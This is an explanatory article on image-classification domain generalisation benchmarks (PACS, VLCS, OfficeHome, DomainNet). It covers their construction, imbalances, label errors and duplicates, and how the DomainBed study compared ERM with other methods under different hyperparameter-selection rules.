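# Domain generalisation benchmarks (PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, DomainNet) and how well they represent real-world variation

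## What a domain is and how generalisation to a new one is tested

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it also works on data from a source it was not trained on. In image classification, the sources are often kinds of picture. A researcher might train a classifier on photographs, paintings and cartoons of dogs, horses and guitars, then count how many sketches of the same things it labels correctly. Four collections of labelled images, PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, are now standard for such tests. Researchers treat the scores as evidence of robustness, meaning that a classifier keeps working when the pictures change, but they disagree about how good that evidence is.

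The worry behind the tests, that a classifier may fail on images from a new source, arose with ordinary photographs. In a 2011 paper, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a classifier to recognise people in one photo collection, Caltech101. Its accuracy was 99.6% on other Caltech101 images and 11.8% on images from another collection, LabelMe, according to *Domain Generalization*, a survey by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021). In the same year as the Torralba and Efros paper, Gilles Blanchard and colleagues stated the general problem formally. Their motivating case was software that sorts the cells in blood samples. It has to work on new patients, whose samples differ from the old ones, and collecting fresh data for each patient is impractical.

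### Domains and shifts

A domain is a joint distribution P(X, Y) over images X and their labels Y, which gives a probability to every pairing of an image with a label. For example, a colour photo of a dog with the label "dog" has a reasonable probability in a domain of photographs and almost none in a domain of sketches, while the reverse is true of a pencil outline of a dog with the same label. A dataset is a finite sample from such a distribution. Zhou and colleagues define a domain this way in their survey, whereas *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), another survey, uses the word for the sampled data.

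A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution behind the training data and the one behind the test data. The joint distribution factors in two ways,

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y),

and the usual names for shifts, as in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), depend on which factor moves:

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not, so the pictures look different but any given picture would still get the same label.
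- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not, so giraffes become more common, say, but look as they did before.
- Concept shift (or concept drift): P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not, as when one collection labels a picture "cup" and another labels the same picture "mug".

Work on domain generalisation mostly assumes covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates the term with a classifier that learns to distinguish cats and dogs from photos and must then label cartoons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, took a similar view of PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, in which the domain changes which images appear but probably does not change how images map to labels.

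That assumption is less innocent than it looks. Zhou and colleagues point out that it is safe where the input causes the label. Where the label causes the input, a change in P(X) will affect P(Y|X) too, and an illustrator who decides to draw a dog and then draws one seems closer to this second case. There is also a mathematical difficulty. Photographs and sketches barely overlap, so the photo domain gives sketches a probability of practically zero, and a conditional probability P(Y|X) is arbitrary at any X that never occurs. The question whether P(Y|X) is "the same" for photos and sketches then has no definite answer. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove this and offer a repair. They first find the cheapest way of moving the training images onto the test images, where the cost is the distance between them (a technique called optimal transport,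 to which they add a term that makes the solution unique). The cost measures the covariate shift. This matching pairs each training image mostly with test images near it, and the average difference between the labels within pairs measures the concept shift. For a classifier h they then derive the bound

test error ≤ training error + L₁ × covariate shift + L₂ × concept shift,

where L₁ depends on how sharply the classifier's output and the loss can change, and L₂ on the loss alone.

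On PACS, the bound was loose but rose and fell with the real test error during training. Chen and Xia measured distance between a network's internal representations of the images, not between the raw pixels. Two images can be close together in one network's representation and far apart in another's, so by this measure the amount of shift in PACS depends partly on the network.

### How the problem differs from its neighbours

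In ordinary testing, a researcher shuffles one collection of images, trains on most of it and tests on the rest. The test images are new but come from the same distribution, so the accuracy measures in-distribution generalisation. Domain generalisation aims for accuracy on out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which come from a different distribution. Domain adaptation has the same aim but lets the researcher train on images from the test domain, typically without their labels.

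| Problem | Images available in training | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised learning | Labelled sketches | Other sketches |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled photos, paintings and cartoons; unlabelled sketches | Sketches |
| Domain generalisation | Labelled photos, paintings and cartoons | Sketches |

Unlabelled sketches are very useful in training. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe computing the mean and variance of the network's features on photos and on sketches, and penalising the difference during training so that the final classifier receives similar features from both. Without any sketches, a researcher can only align photos, paintings and cartoons with one another and hope that the result carries over to sketches. Zhou and colleagues ask whether this is guaranteed, and leave the question to future theory. Gulrajani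 and Lopez-Paz (2021), in the published version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, state that without data from the test domain, every method relies on an assumption that something stays constant across domains, that this assumption differs between methods, and that nobody can test it in advance.

Most research uses several training domains. A smaller branch uses only one, and Zhou and colleagues note that it is close to research on image corruptions, where models train on clean images and are tested on images with added noise or blur. ImageNet-C is the best-known benchmark in that related field.

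### Empirical risk minimisation and pretrained networks

The plainest way to train for an unseen domain is to ignore domains altogether. Pool the images from all the training domains into one list (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), and choose a loss function ℓ that is large when a prediction is bad. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) looks for the classifier f that makes the average loss on this list as small as possible:

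(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, n.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) minimises the average loss over a sample as an estimate of the expected loss over the whole distribution. In domain generalisation, the sample comes from the training domains but the test data do not, so the average estimates the loss on the wrong distribution. ERM is still the baseline that every specialised method has to beat.

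Researchers usually build a classifier on a network that has already been trained, which is called the backbone. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz split the classifier into two parts, f = w ∘ φ, where φ turns an image into a list of numbers (its features) and w turns the features into a label. For φ they took a ResNet-50, a widely used image network that produces 2,048 features per image, pretrained on ImageNet. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million labelled training images in 1,000 classes. To use this backbone on PACS, which has seven classes, researchers replace its final layer with one that has seven outputs.

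There are then two ways to train the network. Fine-tuning updates both the backbone and the new layer. Linear probing trains only the new layer, which for PACS has 14,343 parameters (2,048 weights and one offset for each of the seven classes). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fine-tuned the network but froze the layers that normalise the features.

A test domain is "unseen" if none of the benchmark's images from that domain were used in training. But Mucsányi and colleagues observe that anyone who uses a pretrained network is also using its whole pretraining dataset, so the backbone may well have been trained on pictures of the same kind.

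### The leave-one-domain-out test

All four benchmarks label their images by domain. In the standard test, a researcher trains a model on all the domains but one, measures its accuracy on the one left out, repeats this for each domain, and averages the accuracies. *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* (2023) sets out this calculation for PACS, averaging the accuracies on its four domains (photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches).

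With ERM and a ResNet-50, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained these results, where the ± figures are standard errors.

| Domain left out | Training domains | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Art paintings | Cartoons, photos, sketches | 84.7 ± 0.4 |
| Cartoons | Art paintings, photos, sketches | 80.8 ± 0.6 |
| Photos | Art paintings, cartoons, sketches | 97.2 ± 0.3 |
| Sketches | Art paintings, cartoons, photos | 79.3 ± 1.0 |
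| Average | | 85.5 |

For the sketch row, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz set aside a fifth of the images in each domain. They trained 20 networks on the remaining photos, paintings and cartoons, each with randomly chosen hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which training does not adjust). They kept the network that did best on the set-aside photos, paintings and cartoons, and only then measured its accuracy on sketches. They did all this three times with fresh random choices and averaged the results. Across the four rows, they trained 240 networks to produce the single figure of 85.5.

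The scores behind this average span almost 18 points. Photos are by far the easiest domain to leave out, presumably in part because the backbone was trained on ImageNet, which consists largely of photographs. The average also gives each domain equal weight. *Domain Generalization with Small Data* (2024) lists 3,929 sketches and only 1,670 photos in PACS, so weighting every image equally would give a score of about 83.8. Some researchers prefer to report the score on the worst domain, which is 79.3 here. The right summary depends on the use, and the worst case might matter most to someone who expects an unknown new style but not to someone whose users mainly upload photos.

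The order of steps in the sketch row matters. If Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had picked the hyperparameters that gave the best accuracy on sketches, information about sketches would have leaked into development, and the score would no longer measure generalisation to an unseen domain. Mucsányi and colleagues think that some leakage is unavoidable, because researchers publish their PACS scores and others build on whatever scored well, so after some years the whole field has tuned its methods to those four domains. They call the evaluation of domain generalisation "contradictory", because a domain is no longer new once performance on it has been measured. They recommend choosing hyperparameters on the training domains, using the test domain about once per paper, and replacing benchmarks from time to time.

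### The argument for larger and more varied tests

A score of 85.5 on PACS says how well a classifier copes with a change of domain within PACS. Whether it says much about the changes that a classifier meets in use is a further question, and many researchers suspect that it does not. Their reasons turn up in different papers. Put together, they make an argument for larger and more varied benchmarks:

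1. A test of robustness should reflect the changes that a deployed model meets.
2. PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome are too small and too uniform to reflect those changes.
3. DomainNet and ImageNet-C cover more of those changes.
4. Therefore a realistic test of robustness needs sets such as DomainNet and ImageNet-C.

The first premise is close to a definition. Mucsányi and colleagues describe testing as a laboratory set-up "designed to mimic the deployment scenario closely". Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rely on the same idea when they complain that most datasets in the field do not reflect realistic situations. They say that someone who wanted to classify cartoons could simply collect a small labelled set of cartoons. They suggest medical images from different hospitals, or driving in different cities, as tasks where the problem really arises. Their complaint would apply to a benchmark of any size because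 it is about the kind of task.

PACS has 9,991 images, VLCS 10,729 and OfficeHome 15,588. *Domain Generalization with Small Data* contrasts these with "large-scale benchmarks" such as DomainNet, and recommends the three smaller ones for studying what happens when training images are scarce. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that existing benchmarks may overestimate how robust large pretrained models are, and tests on 33 datasets instead.

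Defenders of the argument can support its third premise with DomainNet, which has more than half a million images, 345 classes and six domains. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) calls it the largest of the five common benchmarks by number of images and classes (the fifth is Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photos from automatic cameras). They can also cite ImageNet-C, a different kind of benchmark, which consists of ImageNet pictures that software has degraded with noise, blur, compression and similar faults. Mucsányi and colleagues list it among the benchmarks for domain generalisation and present it as a simulation of what may go wrong with images in deployment.

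Calling a benchmark "small" or "uniform", or saying it should "cover more", can refer to its number of images, classes or domains, or to the kinds of change between its domains, such as a change of drawing style, camera or image quality. These properties can vary independently. Adding 100,000 sketches to PACS would make it ten times larger but leave it with the same four domains. A few hundred photos from a new hospital could introduce a kind of change that none of the four standard benchmarks contains.

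## What PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and DomainNet contain

The four benchmarks have similar numbers of domains but very different numbers of classes and images.

| Benchmark | Year | Domains | Classes | Images | Average images per class per domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 2012–13 | 4 | 5 | 10,729 | 536 |
| PACS | 2017 | 4 | 7 | 9,991 | 357 |
| OfficeHome | 2017 | 4 | 65 | 15,588 | 60 |
| DomainNet | 2018 | 6 | 345 | 586,575 | 283 |

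The last column shows the average number of images per combination of class and domain, such as "giraffe, cartoon". PACS has 28 such combinations and DomainNet has 2,070, so DomainNet has fewer images per combination on average, despite having 59 times as many images in total. VLCS has the highest average and OfficeHome the lowest, but a higher average doesn't necessarily make a benchmark a better test.

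Researchers still use all four datasets. Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *High-Rate Mixout*, tested a new training method on them and on Terra Incognita. The creators of each dataset wanted to fix some fault in earlier ones. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, had already noticed this pattern in image datasets generally and called it "a bit of a vicious cycle", because the new datasets tended to have the old biases in another form.

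### VLCS

VLCS consists of ordinary photographs from four older collections, each treated as a domain. The reason for this goes back to Torralba and Efros's "Name That Dataset!" experiment, in which they trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 well-known datasets to identify which dataset an image came from. It was right on 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as they added training images.

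This was surprising because the makers of most of these datasets had tried to make them as varied as possible. Differences in subject explain part of the result, since some datasets have more city streets and others more countryside. But when Torralba and Efros cut out just the cars from five datasets, a classifier still identified the right dataset 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. Caltech101 mostly had cars seen from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and in LabelMe small objects often hid part of the car.

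To measure how much these differences reduced performance, they trained a classifier to recognise photos with cars, using one dataset at a time, and tested it on all six datasets in the experiment. They scored it by average precision, which is high when the classifier ranks photos with cars above photos without. Only 50 of the 1,050 test photos in each run had a car, so a random ranking would score about 5 out of 100.

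| Training dataset | Tested on the same dataset | Average over the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 96.9 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 |
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 35.2 | 32.6 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 |
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 |

(The 99.6 and 11.8 for recognising people in Caltech101 and LabelMe come from the same experiment, and are also average precisions rather than accuracies.)

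The average score roughly halves. Caltech101 has the largest drop, but mainly because it is easy to do well on. A classifier trained on it did about as well on other datasets as one trained on MSRC or LabelMe. Caltech101 looks worse on the harder task of locating the car within the photo, where the score fell from 100 to 22.2, compared with an average of 44.8 over all six training datasets. Torralba and Efros concluded that Caltech101 "should have been retired long ago", but it is one of the four domains of VLCS.

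Torralba and Efros blamed several things for the drop. People who build datasets choose different subjects, often through keyword searches that return only certain kinds of picture. Photographers also have habits. In an image search for "mug", almost all the mugs had their handle on the right. Labellers may use different words for the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn". The photos without the object matter too. A PASCAL car detector's average precision fell from 56.3 to 47.1 when Torralba and Efros tested it against car-free photos from all six datasets instead of only PASCAL. They also calculated that one LabelMe car was as useful as 0.26 PASCAL cars for training a detector to be used on PASCAL.

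The problem persists with more data. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* repeats the name-the-dataset experiment with a modern network and three large, varied collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. The network identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33% for guessing.

A year after the original experiment, Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012) turned this diagnosis into a benchmark in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*. They used five classes that PASCAL VOC 2007, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09 all contain: bird, car, chair, dog and person. They found that adding training photos from other datasets could make classifiers perform worse. For cars, classifiers trained only on the dataset they were tested on had an average precision of 0.743, compared with 0.699 for one trained on all four.

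Their remedy was to give each dataset i its own vector of weights

wᵢ = w + Δᵢ,

where w is common to all the datasets and Δᵢ stands for the bias of dataset i. The training procedure looks for a w that classifies all the photos well, and keeps each Δᵢ small. For a dataset that was not in the training data, Khosla and colleagues dropped the Δᵢ and used w alone. They tested this by holding out one dataset at a time, which is the leave-one-domain-out test in all but name. On the held-out datasets, average precision was 2.8% higher than for a classifier that simply pooled the training data.

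Khosla and colleagues used more than 30,000 examples and scored one class at a time, such as whether a photo contained a car. In the present version of VLCS, a model has to identify which of the five objects a photo shows. Photos with none of them can't be used for that, which is probably why only 10,729 remain. *Unbiased Metric Learning* (Chen Fang, Ye Xu and Daniel Rockmore, 2013) used the same datasets and classes, and researchers now usually cite it for VLCS. The name comes from the initials of VOC, LabelMe, Caltech and SUN.

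Some VLCS domains differ from each other more than others do. Cappio Borlino, D'Innocente and Tommasi (2021), in *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines*, point out that Caltech photos centre on a single object, while the other three collections show whole scenes. They attribute the remaining differences mainly to camera, lighting and point of view.

### PACS

Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) argued in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* that VLCS was too easy now that pretrained deep networks had closed much of the gap between one photo collection and another. They also thought that photo-only benchmarks did not reflect the purpose of domain generalisation. Anyone who needs a classifier for a new sort of photo can usually collect enough photos to train one, but sketches, or paintings in a particular style, may not exist in sufficient numbers.

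Li and colleagues built PACS from four sources and kept the seven classes that the sources had in common: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. The photos came from Caltech256, Sketchy and Google Images. The sketches came from Sketchy and TU-Berlin, and all the art paintings and cartoons came from Google Images. Li and colleagues could use the existing labels for Caltech256, Sketchy and TU-Berlin, but they do not explain how they checked the pictures from Google Images.

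To show that PACS was harder than VLCS, Li and colleagues compared the accuracy of two networks on each domain, one trained on other images from that domain and one trained on the three remaining domains. The second network's accuracy was lower by an average of 20.2% for PACS and 10.0% for VLCS. They treated the within-domain accuracy as a ceiling, so this drop is the most that a domain generalisation method could recover. They also examined the features that a pretrained network computes from the images. These features formed separate clusters for the different domains in PACS, while the domains in VLCS were hard to tell apart.

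This is good evidence that PACS was the harder test for 2017 networks, which were pretrained on photographs. It is weaker evidence about the images themselves, since a network with different pretraining might perform better on sketches.

In the same paper, Li and colleagues proposed a method that extends Khosla and colleagues' idea to deep networks. Each domain's weights have a shared part and a domain-specific part, and the method uses only the shared part on a new domain. As a baseline, they fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained AlexNet on the pooled training domains, which is plain ERM.

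| Benchmark | Domain left out | Plain fine-tuning (%) | New method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Art paintings | 63.30 | 62.86 |
| PACS | Cartoons | 63.13 | 66.97 |
| PACS | Photos | 87.70 | 89.50 |
| PACS | Sketches | 54.07 | 57.51 |
| PACS | Average | 67.05 | 69.21 |
| VLCS | Caltech101 | 93.40 | 93.63 |
| VLCS | LabelMe | 62.11 | 63.49 |
| VLCS | PASCAL VOC 2007 | 68.41 | 69.99 |
| VLCS | SUN09 | 64.16 | 61.32 |
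| VLCS | Average | 72.02 | 72.11 |

On VLCS, the baseline beat every earlier method in the comparison, the best of which scored 68.60. The new method improved on the baseline by only 0.09 points. Li and colleagues attributed this small improvement to the gap between the VLCS datasets, which they thought was too small to justify the extra parameters. On PACS, the improvement was 2.16 points.

One older method, uDICA, scored 68.00 on PACS, beating plain fine-tuning. Li and colleagues attributed this mostly to its score of 91.78 on photos, which they discounted because photos are so abundant that they are the least useful domain to generalise to. By the same reasoning, a quarter of every PACS average comes from that domain. The domain sizes don't fit the benchmark's motivation very well either, since sketches were supposed to be scarce but are the largest domain in PACS, while photos are the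 smallest.

### OfficeHome

PACS has striking differences between its domains but only seven classes. OfficeHome, from the same year, has 65, all everyday objects from offices and homes. Hemanth Venkateswara and colleagues introduced it in *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017). They wanted a domain adaptation dataset large enough to train deep networks, and the usual one, Office, has only 4,110 images of 31 kinds of object.

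They wrote a program that searched several search engines and online image directories for about 120 objects. It brought back over 100,000 images. They then removed pictures that did not show the right object, and dropped objects with too few pictures. The result has four domains:

- Art (2,427 images): paintings, sketches, ornaments and other artistic depictions.
- Clipart (4,365 images).
- Product (4,439 images): pictures of an object without a background, as in a shop's catalogue.
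- Real-World (4,357 images): photos from an ordinary camera.

OfficeHome's Art domain mixes styles, including paintings and sketches, that PACS puts in separate domains. Product and Real-World both consist largely of photographs. Cappio Borlino and colleagues fine-tuned a small network, ResNet-18, on three domains at a time and tested it on the fourth. Its accuracy was 75.72% on Real-World and 73.50% on Product, but 57.14% on Art and 46.96% on Clipart. Two of the four domains in the OfficeHome average therefore suit a backbone pretrained on photos.

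### DomainNet

DomainNet was also built for domain adaptation, in this case with several training domains. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* because they considered the existing datasets small, limited to narrow settings such as offices or museums, and close to saturation. Methods had reached about 90% on Office and about 99% on a set of handwritten and printed digits.

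Five of DomainNet's six domains are clipart, infographics, paintings, photos (labelled "real") and sketches. Peng and colleagues collected them by entering a class name and a domain name, such as "aeroplane painting", into several search engines. This produced 1.2 million images, and twenty annotators spent about 2,500 hours removing the irrelevant ones. Two annotators checked each image, and it was kept only if both accepted it. This left about 423,500 images, or 35%. If both annotators looked at all 1.2 million, each viewing lasted less than four seconds on average.

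The sixth domain comes from "Quick, Draw!", an online game in which players sketch a given word against the clock while a neural network tries to guess it. Peng and colleagues took 500 drawings for each class, 172,500 in all. The game stores each drawing as a series of points, so they joined the points with smooth curves to make images. The annotators checked only the pictures from the search engines, so a Quick Draw label is just the word the player was asked to draw.

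Published totals for DomainNet disagree, apparently because of a misprint. A table in the DomainNet paper gives 569,010 images, but the subtotals of 423,500 and 172,500 add up to 596,000, and the paper's average of 1,728 images per class across 345 classes gives about 596,200. The total was almost certainly 596,010, with two digits swapped in print. Most later papers use 586,575, the size of a cleaned version that Peng and colleagues released afterwards. Cleaning therefore removed about 9,400 images, or 1.6%, although the printed total makes the cleaned version look 17,565 images larger than the original.

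The six domains differ a good deal in size and difficulty. Peng and colleagues trained AlexNet on 70% of each domain and tested it on the remaining 30% and on the other domains.

| Domain | Average images per class | Trained on the same domain (%) | Trained on the best single other domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 141 | 65.5 | 36.9 (photos) |
| Infographics | 154 | 27.7 | 10.2 (photos) |
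| Paintings | 219 | 57.6 | 33.9 (photos) |
| Quick Draw | 500 | 68.0 | 11.8 (sketches) |
| Photos | 508 | 72.8 | 41.6 (paintings) |
| Sketches | 204 | 56.3 | 23.1 (photos) |

Infographics and Quick Draw both have very low scores in the last column, but for different reasons. A network can learn Quick Draw drawings well from other Quick Draw drawings, but what it learns from sketches, photos or paintings is of little use for them, so the low score reflects a large domain shift. Infographics are hard even for a network trained on infographics. Clipart has the same 345 classes and slightly fewer images, yet the network did more than twice as well on it. The number of classes, which Peng and colleagues thought was the main source of DomainNet's difficulty, therefore doesn't explain the low score on infographics. The cause must be the images themselves, which tend to combine text, charts and several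 objects on one page. The low score is partly due to hard or ambiguous images and only partly to domain shift.

### Imbalance, label errors and duplicates

The averages in the last column of the opening table hide large differences between classes. *Domain Generalization under Conditional and Label Shifts via Variational Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) lists the number of PACS images for every class and domain.

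| Domain | Dog | Elephant | Giraffe | Guitar | Horse | House | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art paintings | 379 | 255 | 285 | 184 | 201 | 295 | 449 |
| Cartoons | 389 | 457 | 346 | 135 | 324 | 288 | 405 |
| Photos | 189 | 202 | 182 | 186 | 199 | 280 | 432 |
| Sketches | 772 | 740 | 753 | 608 | 816 | 80 | 160 |

PACS has ten times as many sketched horses as sketched houses. This is probably because all the houses came from TU-Berlin, which has exactly 80 sketches in each category, while Sketchy added several hundred of each animal.

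In PACS, houses make up 17% of the photos but 2% of the sketches, and people make up 26% of the photos but 4% of the sketches. The domains therefore differ by label shift as well as the covariate shift that most researchers have in mind. Because so few of the sketches show houses, a classifier could get all of those wrong and lose only two percentage points of accuracy on sketches.

Liu and colleagues designed a method that corrects for differences in class frequency. When they removed the correction step, average accuracy fell from 77.55% to 74.61% on PACS and from 76.92% to 73.70% on VLCS. They had tuned the method on the PACS sketches, so the PACS figures may be somewhat inflated. Still, the drop of about three points on both benchmarks suggests that class imbalance has a meaningful effect on accuracy.

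VLCS is more uneven than PACS. Its four domains contain 1,415 images (Caltech101), 2,656 (LabelMe), 3,282 (SUN09) and 3,376 (PASCAL), and people dominate all of them. SUN09 has 1,261 photos labelled "person" but only 31 labelled "dog" and 21 labelled "bird". VLCS averages 536 images per class per domain, the highest of the four benchmarks, but this average is a poor guide to how well it tests bird recognition.

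OfficeHome is less imbalanced in absolute terms, but its classes are small, with between 15 and 99 images per domain. With 15 test images, one more correct answer raises accuracy on that class by almost seven points.

DomainNet has exactly 500 Quick Draw drawings of each class, but the number of images per class varies widely in its other domains. The paintings include 10 floor lamps and 838 nails, while the sketches include only 23 nails. I suspect many of the 838 are painted fingernails, since a search for "nail painting" is likely to return them.

 

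Few counts of wrong labels in the four sets have been published, but how each set was made suggests where to expect them. VLCS allows only one label per photo, and many photos in LabelMe, SUN09 and PASCAL show whole scenes. A street scene may well contain both a car and a person, and a classifier that names the unlabelled one is marked wrong even though it is in the photo. Khosla and colleagues avoided this problem by testing for one class at a time. Single labels may partly explain why AlexNet scored 93.40% on Caltech101, where photos show single objects, and between 62% and 69% on the other three.

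DomainNet's list of classes has a similar problem. "Cup", "mug" and "coffee cup" are separate classes, and so are "truck" and "pickup truck", and "cake" and "birthday cake". A picture from a search engine gets its label from the search term that found it. An annotator who sees a mug among the results for "cup" has no strong reason to reject it, so near-identical pictures can end up with different labels. The drawn domains also contain some photographs.

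The clearest evidence of duplicates is in DomainNet. Different search engines often return the same picture, and one picture can appear in the results for two classes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use the cleaned total of 586,575, and their published code deletes a list of duplicate images from the download. PACS may contain a subtler kind of overlap. It takes both photos and sketches from Sketchy, where people drew each sketch from a particular photo in the same collection. Some PACS sketches may therefore show the same horse or giraffe, in the same pose, as one of its photos.

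## What differences in score mean

Li and colleagues introduced PACS in 2017 with a new method that averaged 69.2% on it. By 2020 the best published average was 87.8%, for a method called RSC, according to a table of past results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compiled. Most of the papers behind this 18.6-point rise proposed new ways of training, but these probably don't explain most of it. Plain ERM improved by 18.5 points, from 67.05% with an AlexNet in 2017 to 85.5% with the ResNet-50 that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fine-tuned.

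### Why scores before 2020 were hard to compare

New methods often came with newer backbones. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a move from AlexNet to ResNet-18 and then ResNet-50. In 2020, most work on PACS and VLCS still used ResNet-18, according to the first version of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's paper. When they changed only the backbone, from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, ERM's accuracy rose from 79.1 to 85.5 on PACS and from 60.0 to 66.5 on OfficeHome.

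Papers also differed in image augmentation, the random changes made to training images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cropped and flipped images, altered their colours and turned one in ten grey. Some of these changes imitate a change of domain, since a grey photo, like a pencil sketch, lacks colour. With a ResNet-50, augmentation raised ERM's accuracy on PACS from 83.2% to 85.5% but lowered it on OfficeHome from 67.7% to 66.5%.

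Finally, some papers did not explain how the hyperparameters were chosen, so readers could not tell whether the values had been picked for their performance on the test domain.

### The DomainBed study

To compare methods on equal terms, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote DomainBed, a software package that fixes the backbone, the augmentation, the data splits and the search for hyperparameters. They used it to run ERM and 13 other algorithms, including these:

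- CORAL penalises differences between the training domains in the mean and covariance of the network's features.
- DANN trains a second network to guess an image's domain from its features, and trains the first network to make this hard.
- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same final layer is best in every training domain.
- Group DRO gives more weight to the domains with the largest errors.
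- Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains.
- RSC repeatedly discards the features that respond most strongly, so that the network has to use others.

CORAL, for example, minimises

ERM loss + λ Σ (‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + ‖Cᵢ − Cⱼ‖²), summed over pairs of training domains i and j,

where μᵢ and Cᵢ are the mean and covariance of the features in domain i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, CORAL is just ERM.

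The algorithms were tested on the four standard benchmarks, on Terra Incognita, and on two artificial sets of handwritten digits. In Rotated MNIST, each domain contains digits turned by a different angle. Colored MNIST has two classes of digits, coloured red or blue. The shape of a digit predicts its label 75% of the time in all three domains. Colour predicts the label 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in another, but the relationship reverses in the third, where the same colour rule is right only 10% of the time.

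Every pairing of algorithm and held-out domain got the same random search as ERM on PACS, with 20 combinations of hyperparameters and three repetitions. The learning rate, for instance, could be anywhere from 0.00001 to about 0.0003. Each repetition drew new combinations, so the standard errors include variation from the search, which earlier papers often left out. With 14 algorithms and 31 held-out domains, this comes to 26,040 networks. The full study used 58,000, probably because one of the selection rules below needs many extra networks.

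### Three rules for choosing hyperparameters

Any rule for choosing hyperparameters assumes something about how the test domain relates to the training domains. For this reason, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat the rule as part of the method, and call a method without one incomplete. They compared three rules, which work as follows when sketches are the held-out domain of PACS:

1. Training-domain validation, the rule behind the PACS scores given earlier: keep whichever of the 20 networks is most accurate on the set-aside photos, paintings and cartoons. This assumes that sketches are similar enough to the training domains for the same network to do well on both.
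2. Leave-one-domain-out validation: for each of the 20 combinations, train three networks, each without one of the training domains, and measure each network's accuracy on the domain it missed. Take the combination with the best average, use it to train a new network on photos, paintings and cartoons, and test that network on sketches. This assumes that sketches differ from the training domains in much the same way as those differ from one another.
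3. Test-domain validation, or the "oracle": take the same 20 networks as in the first rule, but keep the one that is most accurate on 20% of the sketches, and test it on the rest.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider the oracle a valid way to benchmark, since anyone with labelled sketches could train on them. To limit the oracle's advantage, they checked each network on sketches only once, at the end of training.

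| Selection rule | ERM (%) | CORAL (%) | CORAL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 66.6 | 67.5 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.2 | 65.0 | 1.8 |
| Test-domain oracle | 68.7 | 69.2 | 0.5 |

Averaged over all seven datasets, ERM's score varies by 5.5 points depending on the rule, which is several times CORAL's lead under any one rule.

On Colored MNIST, training-domain validation selects poorly when the reversed domain is the test domain. Networks that rely on colour do best on the validation images, so it selects one of them, and ERM then scores 10.0% on the reversed domain, exactly what colour alone would give. The oracle tends to select networks that rely less on colour, which raises ERM's average on this dataset from 51.5% to 57.8% and IRM's from 52.0% to 67.7%.

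Oracle selection, which tunes on the test domain, also raises ERM's score on Terra Incognita from 46.1 to 53.0. The gain is only 1.2 points on PACS, and the score changes by less than half a point on VLCS, OfficeHome and DomainNet. How much this tuning inflates a score therefore depends heavily on the dataset.

Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates the real task most closely, but it did worse than training-domain validation, possibly because its trial networks are trained on one fewer domain than the final network. The hyperparameters that suit the trial networks may therefore not suit the final one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz took the oracle's higher scores as a sign that better rules might exist, and did not conclude that training-domain validation is the right one.

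### ERM against the other methods

With training-domain validation, CORAL had the highest average accuracy of the 14 algorithms, 67.5% against ERM's 66.6%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement over ERM. They also write that no method beat ERM by more than one point under any of the three model-selection rules, but their table shows CORAL 1.8 points ahead under leave-one-domain-out validation.

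The significance result is weaker evidence against CORAL than it sounds. CORAL's 0.9-point lead is about 2.8 times its standard error, by a rough calculation from the published standard errors. With only three repetitions, that is right at the usual 5% significance threshold. On OfficeHome alone, CORAL leads by 2.2 points, or about five standard errors. However, the best of 13 rivals will tend to score well partly by luck.

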